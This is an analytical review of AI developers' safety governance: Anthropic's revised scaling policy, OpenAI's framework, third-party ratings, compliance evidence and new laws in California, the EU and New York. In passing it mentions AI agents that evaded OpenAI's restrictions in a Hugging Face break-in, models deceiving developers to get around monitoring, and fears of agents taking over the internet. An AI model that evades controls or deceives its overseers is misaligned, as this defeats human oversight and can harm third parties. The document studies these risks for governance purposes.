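California requires a developer to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing the framework it uses to comply with the state's law. This requirement may not cover Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research institute GovAI, notes that the company has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations.

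Anthropic has published nine versions of the RSP since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some changes made the policy stricter, such as the one that let the trust approve outside reviewers. Others loosened it. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its "ASL-3" security standard, which is meant to stop thieves from stealing a model's weights. The new version no longer required protection against employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic argued that this didn't affect the risk much because so few employees could steal a model. That may be right, but Anthropic first applied the standard to a model eight days later, which invites the suspicion that it couldn't have met the old version.

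The RSP's change log explains most revisions in some detail, but its entry for the complete rewrite of February 2026 consists of two sentences and a link to a separate post.

### From a promise to pause to public goals

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the last before the rewrite, Anthropic publicly promised not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic could provide immediately, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same protection. If that was impossible, Anthropic would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also pause training on any new model at least as capable as that one until the new model's security was good enough.

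Version 3.0 dropped this sequence. The table compares the two.

| Question | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if safeguards are inadequate? | Temporary measures or, failing that, withdrawal, deletion or a pause in training | A Risk Report explains whether the benefits justify the risk; no general duty to pause |
| Must the company protect its models from theft by governments? | Yes, once a model dramatically speeds up AI research | Only as a recommendation to the whole industry |
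| What does it promise about future safety work? | To meet standards for more dangerous models, most of them not yet written | To publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which are "not hard commitments" |
| What if competitors are less careful? | A footnote allows Anthropic to lower its safeguards | The strongest safeguards depend on competitors from the start |
| When do the board and trust learn of a decision to deploy? | Before the company goes ahead | Promptly after executives approve a Risk Report |

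The last row has attracted less attention than the pause, but it matters for oversight. Under version 2.2, directors at least heard about a deployment while those who disagreed could still try to stop it.

Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the speed of AI progress, in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead in building such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If all its competitors with such models can already make that argument, Anthropic will wait until it is at least as careful as they are. It also promises to try to match a competitor's better safeguard if doing so would cost no more than it cost the competitor, but it doesn't commit to delaying a model in the meantime.

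None of these promises covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for. The current version also says Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but this adds little because any company is free to pause.

The Roadmap goals are easier to check. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company planned to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that worked at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. It was only moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027, but finished in October 2026. This is a real achievement, though Anthropic chose the goal, designed the comparison and judged the result.

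### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic mainly argues that the risk to society depends on the combined actions of all developers. It says that if one company paused development to build safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Google DeepMind had taken a similar position a year earlier, when its framework described some safeguards as recommendations to the industry that the company might not adopt alone.

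Williams and Freund report a second argument, about honesty. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to provide very expensive safeguards, or even pause, once it declared that a model had reached a threshold, so it had a reason not to make that declaration. This was a practical problem by February 2026. Two weeks after its difficult judgement about Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic removed the threshold in question, which concerned automating the work of a junior researcher, and kept only a much higher one. The change spared Anthropic a subjective judgement. It also removed a duty that might soon have applied, to show that the company had reduced the risk from a misaligned model to an acceptable level.

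The argument about competitors is a forecast. Anthropic acknowledged in February that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and kept that sentence in July. Whether the forecast is right depends largely on how long a pause would last. OpenAI paused for two weeks in August 2026 and still released GPT-6 Astra in early September, so a company can evidently pause briefly and remain among the leaders. It might fall behind if it paused for a year, and state-level security could easily take that long to build.

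Anthropic assumes that its competitors would carry on as before if it stopped. But Williams and Freund point out that a leading company that stopped because it thought its own model was too dangerous would give governments and other developers a strong reason to re-examine other companies' models. They doubt that a Risk Report announcing a high risk would have the same effect if the company deployed the model anyway.

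### Broken trust and unenforceable rules

Some people had understood Anthropic's promise to pause as binding and felt misled. Strictly speaking, the promise was never binding, because the first version of the policy, in 2023, allowed exceptions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 broadened this to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But Anthropic put the promise in the introduction and the exception in a footnote. Williams and Freund think that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

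People may have made decisions based on that impression. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down so. If the promise to pause was one of those practices, it helped Anthropic recruit people before the company dropped it.

Flexible rules are also hard to enforce. Outsiders could not have forced Anthropic to keep its old promise, but they could have seen whether it had withdrawn a model. They can't easily tell whether an argument for safety is "strong" or an effort to match a competitor is "significant". Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether its promises about competitors apply. Williams and Freund conclude that the company is effectively "grading its own homework", because outside review of a Risk Report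 is required only in narrow circumstances.

They also argue that some of the many companies that modelled their frameworks on the RSP may now weaken their promises without adding anything like Risk Reports. And if only regulation can solve the problem, they say, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thought sufficient regulation looked unlikely.

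Defenders reply that the old promise was worth less than it seemed. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They prefer that Anthropic drop the promise openly and publish more, rather than keep it and fall behind, or keep it and then use the footnote to escape from it. They also point out that Anthropic didn't lower any existing safeguard, and that no other leading developer explained its decisions about internal models in such a structured way. Their first reaction to version 3.0 was negative, but they became more positive as they studied it. They think that whether it does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

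I find this persuasive as a defence of honesty, but it leaves out a fourth option. Anthropic could have kept the pause as the default and let the board and trust approve exceptions in public. The company would then have had to justify each decision to go ahead without adequate safeguards, and it could still have responded to a reckless competitor. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and lower them if competitors were careless, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and raises them if competitors are careful or far behind.

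### When a competitor is less careful

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closer to that fourth option. If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
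- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support this claim.

The third condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom but only partly does. Suppose one careless developer blocks half of all dangerous requests, while OpenAI and a third company with the same rule each block 95%. OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be more protective than the careless developer, and the third company could follow. Both could end up only slightly more protective than the careless developer, and if it got worse, they could lower their protections again.

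The first condition should prevent this, but a company could often argue that it meets the condition. Criminals can already use the careless developer's model, so one more weakly protected model seems to add little risk. But if two other companies each weakened their safeguards on this reasoning, criminals would still have two models to use even if the careless developer improved its safeguards or banned them.

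Anthropic relies more on procedure than OpenAI does. If it thinks that AI systems across the industry pose a high risk, and bases a decision to go ahead partly on marginal risk, it must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors in its Risk Report. It must also describe the benefits of going ahead and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the report. This allows people who don't run the company to refuse approval, which OpenAI's clause doesn't.

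Anthropic has no rule that its safeguards must stay above a competitor's. Its main fixed minimum is a promise to maintain its current protections against chemical and biological weapons. The policy also doesn't specify who decides whether marginal risk played a major role, so executives who want to avoid a vote have a reason to base their case on other grounds. Each company could fix the larger gap in its clause by copying the other company's.

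### Calls to slow down together

If competitors carry on when one company pauses, the obvious answer is for companies to slow down together. Amodei called for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and because the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He worried that within six to twelve months, a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

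Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. This was consistent with its view of pausing alone, but it meant the pledge itself did not slow anything down.

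Amodei warned that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support, and asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

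American antitrust law generally protects companies that lobby for regulation together, but not companies that privately agree to hold back their products. Public statements such as "we will slow down if the others do" fall somewhere between the two. Whatever the merits of this suit, the legal risk is a real problem for companies, but it can also be an excuse not to pause. A company can argue that pausing alone would be harmful and that pausing together might be illegal.

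### The statement against Anthropic and the company's reply

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the AI pioneer Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. This range makes them hard to dismiss as one faction, but they probably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead.

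Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters the next day. They wanted a ban on using AI models to build more capable successors.

Anthropic's fullest public answer to this kind of criticism came on 30 November, in Amodei's second essay. He argued that stopping AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build it first and people would lose its benefits. He described a "race to the top" as showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition for staff and customers to spread them. He admitted that this works better for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic is running both races at once, which is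 a bad trade-off if its idea of the top is still "woefully inadequate".

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks, and might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety and security by January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to the model's release, but *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Nolan and Lotz, 2026) reports a delay to training. Johnson also quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its software for detecting misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. The company was also moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, from building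 models to work on safety and security.

Anthropic took these substantial steps without waiting for its competitors, which counts against the strongest version of its own argument from February. Investors didn't seem to mind, since the shares rose about 7% when the market opened, but one morning's trading is weak evidence about what a longer pause would cost.

Amodei wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a new waiting period of 14 days. That might be long enough to find an obvious fault, but METR's review of Anthropic's last Risk Report appeared 16 weeks after the date it covered.

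Amodei wrote that Anthropic hoped to formalise these steps over time. When the company updated its RSP page on 2 December, the July version was still current. Until Anthropic writes the waiting period into the policy, it can shorten or drop that period without asking the board to amend the policy.

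## What studies and the record show about performance

The wording of a company's rules is weak evidence of how well it governs itself, because a company can ignore a promise that looks binding and keep one it could easily drop. There are four separate questions about performance: whether a company has a safety policy, how good the policy is on paper, whether the company follows it, and whether following it reduces harm. Researchers have mostly studied the first two, because anyone can read a published policy.

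METR's comparison of safety policies records whether each policy contains elements such as a timetable for evaluations, internal and external oversight, and a procedure for updates. This helps identify gaps, but the bar is low because even a policy with no conditions for halting work counts. Six companies, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu (now called Z.ai), promised at the Seoul summit to publish a framework but had not done so by early 2026.

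### How the policies score on paper

The most detailed study of quality comes from SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management. Semafor covered an early round of its ratings in July 2025 in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*. In December, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) published the full method in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria they had adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

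The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Each criterion has a checklist. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 25% for partial treatment, 50% for decent treatment with important gaps, and 100% only for exemplary treatment. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

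Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard comes from industries that have had decades to develop their methods, and the researchers describe it as aspirational, so Anthropic's low score doesn't mean that it does only a third of what it should. The scores are more useful for comparing companies and finding particular gaps.

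The governance group has six parts with different weights. The table gives the results for four companies.

| Part of the governance score | Weight | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | 44% | 28% | 13% | 21% |
| Advice and challenge | 20% | 39% | 48% | 14% | 4% |
| Audit | 20% | 50% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Oversight | 20% | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0% |
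| Culture | 10% | 63% | 20% | 12% | 58% |
| Transparency | 5% | 72% | 53% | 28% | 37% |
| Governance as a whole | | 49% | 35% | 12% | 16% |

OpenAI's 45% for oversight is the average of two scores. The first depends on whether a committee of the board oversees risk decisions. OpenAI got 90% because its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and the board can reverse a decision. The second depends on whether some body outside the board also provides oversight. OpenAI's framework mentions none, so it got 0%. Oversight makes up a fifth of the governance score, so it contributes 9 of OpenAI's 35 points there. Governance is a quarter of the total, so oversight contributes only about 2 of the company's 33 points overall.

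Anthropic scored 25% for its board, which received reports but had no designated risk committee in the policy, and 75% for its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The average is 50%, which puts Anthropic ahead of OpenAI on oversight. This is odd because OpenAI's board could reverse a release, while Anthropic's trust only received the reports and was consulted on changes to the policy. Under the rubric, a company gains more from having two bodies than from giving one of them real power. If the board committee counted for two thirds of the score instead of half, OpenAI would lead by 60% to 42%.

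Across all twelve companies, the strongest part of governance was the procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with a model. Ten companies scored at least 50% for it. They did much worse on the people and bodies who might stop a bad decision:

- Only G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, described a dedicated risk committee at management level.
- Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail, and it was unclear whether this person was meant to make decisions or challenge them.
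- Seven companies scored zero for internal audit. Microsoft did best with 50%, because it places its framework under the company's independent internal audit, though perhaps only to check that staff follow procedure.
- No company promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since given outside evaluators some publication rights, so the last result is partly out of date. The paper also graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the promise to pause.

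Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75% for governance, compared with a median of 20%, but only 39% for risk analysis. They suggest that companies could improve their governance by adopting existing methods, whereas nobody has yet developed good methods for some of the risk analysis. This seems right, since a company can set up a risk committee within weeks but has no established way to estimate the probability that its model will help someone build a weapon. However, a company could raise its score just as much by copying another company's wording, which is even easier than adopting its methods.

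G42's results call for some caution. It came third overall and second on governance with 38%, ahead of OpenAI, but SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, so the company probably knew what its examiners were looking for. The researchers disclose this help and publish their reasoning for all 780 scores so that readers can check it.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index*. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, from published policies to lawsuits. They also sent out a questionnaire, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

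Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, then graded the companies. Each expert graded only the areas they knew about and decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence. A company's grade in each of six areas was the average of the experts' grades, and its overall grade was the average of those six.

Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On governance and accountability, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+. Alibaba Cloud got a D- and the other four failed.

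Three of the governance grade's four headings cover whistleblowing: whether the policy is public, how good it is, and whether employees can safely use it. The fourth covers the company's legal structure, so the grade has little to do with release gates. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, and both policies scored at or near zero on how the company investigates a report and checks that the system works.

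In the index's assessment of safety frameworks, reviewers criticised OpenAI for letting its leadership override the Safety Advisory Group, and the index recommends removing that power. The index also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment without executives' agreement.

Changes between editions are hard to interpret. Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025) reports that the previous edition covered eight companies and found the top performers pulling further ahead. Since then, OpenAI has dropped from a C+ to a C and xAI from a D to an F, while Meta has risen from a D to a D+. But OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that counts as a C+. The panel also gained a member, and the institute added headings on safety incidents and military use.

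The reviewers were more worried by their finding that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic had weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had put anything durable in its place. That is a fair description of the pause commitments, but five of the companies had also published or expanded their frameworks.

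The index partly measures agreement with the institute. The headings under information sharing include whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. A company could reasonably decline either. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, its handling of GPT-6 Astra or its dismissal of three safety researchers.

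### Where the two gradings disagree

Both SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute graded five of the same companies.

| Company | Governance, Stelling and colleagues | Safety framework, AI Safety Index | Governance and accountability, AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | B- | B |
| OpenAI | 35% | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| Meta | 15% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | C | C- |

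The index and SaferAI both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the index took its headings for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used some of the evidence SaferAI had gathered, although the index's reviewers gave their own grades.

Below the top two, the order is exactly reversed. xAI's position depends heavily on its score of 58% for culture, almost three times OpenAI's. It earned that score for writing that it takes safety seriously, for protecting whistleblowers and for a possible survey of employees. But the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. SaferAI followed its own rules, since xAI did write those sentences, but a grade for culture means little when the only evidence is the company's description of itself.

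Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework replaced the three councils named in version 2.0 with an "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues lowered the company's score for this, although their summary still praises it for having the councils. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 evidence sheet also listed the councils, but marked them as coming from the older version. Google may not have changed anything internally, but outsiders can no longer tell from the framework who decides.

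The SaferAI scores are more useful to an investor or regulator who wants to know what a company has promised. The index gives a better general impression of how the company behaves, but its grades are harder to trace to particular facts. Neither is a good guide to whether a particular release decision was sound.

### Whether companies do what they promise

There has been much less research on compliance. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen leading companies on what each had publicly disclosed about keeping the promises it made to the American government in 2023. Companies scored worst on protecting their models' weights. A low score there could mean that a company had poor security, or that it had good security and didn't disclose it.

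This problem affects nearly all outside research on compliance. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company with strong internal practices and a short policy will score worse than one with weak practices and a long policy. They also assume that companies will do what they have written.

xAI shows why this assumption can fail. The company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, a document similar to a system card, although it had committed to sharing its test results. It published one the following month. By then customers had been using the model for weeks, so the information came too late for anyone deciding whether to rely on it at launch.

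xAI also changed the rules around the same time. Its draft framework from February 2025 had set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, and Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded them. The final version, in August, no longer contained those thresholds. It also dropped a commitment to have outside experts test the company's safeguards, and in many places it replaced "would" with "may". A draft doesn't bind anyone, and xAI may have concluded that the thresholds were badly chosen. But it published no explanation, so outsiders can't tell whether it had learned something or wanted to avoid a rule that its new model had already broken.

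OpenAI's testing raises a different timing problem. The company told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". This doesn't necessarily break any promise, but it means many employees were using the model before outsiders had finished checking it for dangers. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing fitted in with internal use. The others may well do the same or worse, and penalizing OpenAI for disclosing this would give them a good reason to stay silent.

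None of the nine companies had run a *human uplift trial* on the flagship model that the index examined. In such a trial, researchers measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task by comparing those who have access to it with those who don't. OpenAI's threshold for biology depends on how much a model would help a novice, so a trial like this would provide close to the evidence that a release decision needs. But the trials are slow and expensive, and a company that releases a model every few months will be tempted to rely on automated tests.

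Accusations of rushed testing, like the one Adam Raine's parents make about GPT-4o in their lawsuit against OpenAI, are harder to check. Courts can order a company to hand over internal messages and test records, so lawsuits may eventually produce better evidence about this than any index has.

The best evidence about compliance so far comes from people with access. For example, Anthropic found lapses in its own records, and METR disagreed with the company about a threshold. But one company's disclosures can't show how often developers in general break their own rules.

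### How safety staff gain and lose influence

Whether a company follows its policy depends partly on the employees whose job is to raise objections. Researchers have interviewed people in these jobs, but the main studies predate most safety frameworks and concern the ethics of ordinary products.

In *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova and colleagues found that many companies acted on concerns about responsible AI only under outside pressure, such as bad publicity. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali and colleagues interviewed staff whose job was to bring ethics into product development, and described three obstacles: launch dates took priority over ethical problems, managers rewarded what they could measure, and frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships that staff relied on. As a result, people who raised a problem often took a considerable personal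 risk.

Release gates should give safety staff some leverage. If a launch requires a safety report, the product manager needs their cooperation, whereas without that requirement they have to persuade the manager to delay. Capability thresholds also give them numbers to cite. But a gate can't protect a reviewer whose team the company dissolves or whose manager wants a quick answer. OpenAI had a formal launch process in April 2025, and it still put good test scores ahead of its experts' unease about GPT-4o.

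The reviewers for the AI Safety Index similarly concluded that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba were not consistent with their policies. Meta was the clearest case, because its policy scored reasonably well but the company had enforced an agreement that barred someone from criticising it. A few cases like this can matter more than the policy, because employees deciding whether to speak up will look at what happened to others who did.

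Interviews are also biased, because people who have lost an argument or their job have more reason to talk to a researcher than people whose manager quietly agreed with them. These studies are therefore good evidence of how influence fails, but they can't establish how often it does. Interviewing the managers on the other side of the same disputes would help.

### Why refusals are hard to see

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra became public because the press found out about the cancelled launch. Most refusals would probably go unnoticed. Outsiders wouldn't notice the rejection of a model they had never heard of, and if reviewers asked for another month of work, the delay would look like any other in a software project.

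Staff also change their plans because they expect a refusal. A team that knows a model will fail a deception test may retrain it before submitting it, or abandon it without asking for approval. The gate has then worked well, but even the company's own records would show no refusal. A company with a strict gate and careful teams could therefore have the same record as one whose reviewers approve everything.

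The number of refusals is a poor measure of a review board's quality, because a board can change projects without rejecting them. Stanford's ethics panel rejected nothing in its first year but got some researchers to change their designs. For an AI developer, a better record would list what reviewers asked for, whether the team did it, and whether test results changed between the first submission and the release. Companies could publish a summary of this record without revealing much about unreleased products.

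### Whether gates reduce harm

Nobody has isolated the effect of a release gate on harm. To do so, researchers would need to know what would have happened without the gate, and there are too few leading developers for a good comparison. A company with a strict gate probably also has a larger safety team, better monitoring and more cautious leaders, any of which could explain a better safety record.

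The AI Safety Index grades both governance and current harms, but it covers only nine companies with very different products, so its grades can't show whether companies with better governance cause less harm. Anthropic got the best grades in both areas, and xAI and Mistral failed both. But Z.ai failed governance and got a C- for current harms, while Meta got a D+ for governance and a D- for harms. Meta's harms grade is lower partly because it has far more users and a longer history, which includes a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. The harms grades also rely heavily on benchmark scores, which the reviewers thought understated the real damage.

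The worst harms are also too rare for a count of them to show whether release gates work. Suppose each of five developers had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and gates cut this to 0.5%. The chance of no catastrophe in twenty years would be about 37% without gates and 61% with them. Twenty quiet years would therefore be only weak evidence that the gates had worked.

More common harms are easier to count, but the counts can mislead. As with reports of misuse, a rise may only reflect better monitoring. If one company refuses to release a model, people who wanted to misuse it may turn to a competitor's. The company's record then improves, but the public is no safer. Companies also tend to introduce several measures at once, which is one reason nobody can say why newer Claude models attacked less often in the UK institute's simulations.

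Researchers could still test whether a release gate catches the faults it is meant to catch. A company could give its reviewers a model with a planted fault, such as a tendency to hide its mistakes, and see whether they notice it before approving the release. It could also have two groups of reviewers judge the same evidence separately and compare their decisions. Neither experiment would measure harm to the public, but reviewers who missed most of the planted faults would be unlikely to catch real ones.

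## What the law requires of internal governance

A developer that ignores its own safety framework may now be breaking the law in some places. California and the European Union already regulate how developers of the most advanced models manage risk internally, and New York's rules take effect on 1 January 2027. All three leave the decision to release a model to the company.

| | California: SB 53 | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | New York: RAISE Act |
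|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market; the Act presumes this above 10^25 calculations | Developers that meet much the same tests as in California |
| What they must write | A public framework, and a report on each new model | A framework and model reports, which go to the EU's AI Office | As in California |
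| Who must be responsible | The company chooses, but must describe its governance practices | Someone for each of the Code's four responsibilities, including oversight | As in California |
| What they must report | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life; regular summaries of risk from internal use | Serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
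| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

### California's SB 53

Senate Bill 53 came a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047 (Goodwin, 2025). The new law mainly requires companies to disclose what they do. In its framework, a large developer must describe how it sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards and protects the weights of unreleased models. It must also explain how it reviews its risk assessments before releasing a model or using one extensively inside the company.

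The framework that SB 53 requires has to cover the "internal governance practices" that ensure staff carry out the rest of it. But the law doesn't require a safety committee, a risk officer or a veto, so a company could meet this requirement by briefly describing what it already does.

The law is stricter about keeping to the framework. California's *SB 53* requires a large developer to implement the framework it has written and forbids it from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. This gives companies a reason to write that they "may" consult outsiders rather than promise an outside test before every release, because skipping a promised test would break the law.

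When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. According to the statute's text on the legal database CounselStack, the company can include this information in a system card instead of a separate document.

A separate rule covers models that only employees use. The company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This partly addresses Apollo Research's concern that nobody outside a company would know what it was running. But the state gets only a summary, which the law exempts from public records requests.

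The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights, only if this leads to death or injury. It also covers harm from an actual catastrophe. The only other incidents it covers are those in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The break-in at Hugging Face, the best-known failure of a developer's internal controls in 2026, might not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. It injured nobody, so OpenAI's clearest reason to report it would be deception. OpenAI's agents evaded its restrictions, but lawyers could argue about whether the agents had deceived the company. The law also excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, though this exception probably wouldn't apply because ExploitGym tests hacking skill.

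### Protection for employees in California

SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of these incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company need not share the report with that person.

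The last requirement could matter more than the channel itself, because it gets warnings to directors who would otherwise depend on management to pass them on. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that, according to The New York Times, OpenAI ignored cybersecurity concerns its staff had raised months before the Hugging Face break-in. Company emails seen by the newspaper showed executives calling for faster testing.

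The whistleblower protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't mention journalists or outside evaluators, so a dispute like the one over Tomek Korbak's contact with METR may fall outside it, whoever was right.

### The penalty and a first lawsuit

SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is small for the companies the law covers. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding on the day of the White House meeting in September 2026 (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The maximum fine would be about 0.003% of that amount. An investigation could worry a company more, because it might reveal internal records.

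Private plaintiffs have already cited SB 53 in court. Duball reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in. They allege that OpenAI violated a law against unauthorised access to computer data, and use SB 53 to argue that the agents' autonomy is not a sufficient defence. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53 itself, so the plaintiffs can't collect them.

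### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which are risks of large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Code of Practice is one way to meet this duty. A company can refuse to sign it, as Meta did in 2025, but must then show that it complies in another way.

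The Code sets more detailed requirements than SB 53 for how a company organises itself. The company must assign four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A board committee or an independent council can provide the oversight. The company must also provide enough staff and money for the work, and remind employees of its whistleblowing policy every year.

The Code doesn't require the oversight body to have the power to stop a release. A company could meet the oversight requirement with a committee that reads reports and asks questions, while the chief executive makes the final decision on releases.

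Before putting a model on the EU market, a signatory must send the AI Office a *model report* that explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion. A company acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report first and complete it up to 15 working days later. The AI Office doesn't have to approve either version, so the model can go on sale before officials have finished reading the report.

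METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to comply with both the Code and SB 53, has developers start assessing risks when they begin a model's main training run, long before the report. It suggests quick checks each time the effective computing power used in training doubles, before new teams get access to the model, and before the company uses the model to run important internal operations. A developer must repeat the full assessment at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, with some exceptions.

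METR added that it did not believe its template reduced risks to acceptable levels. It had written the template to help companies meet legal requirements, not to recommend what they should do if free to choose.

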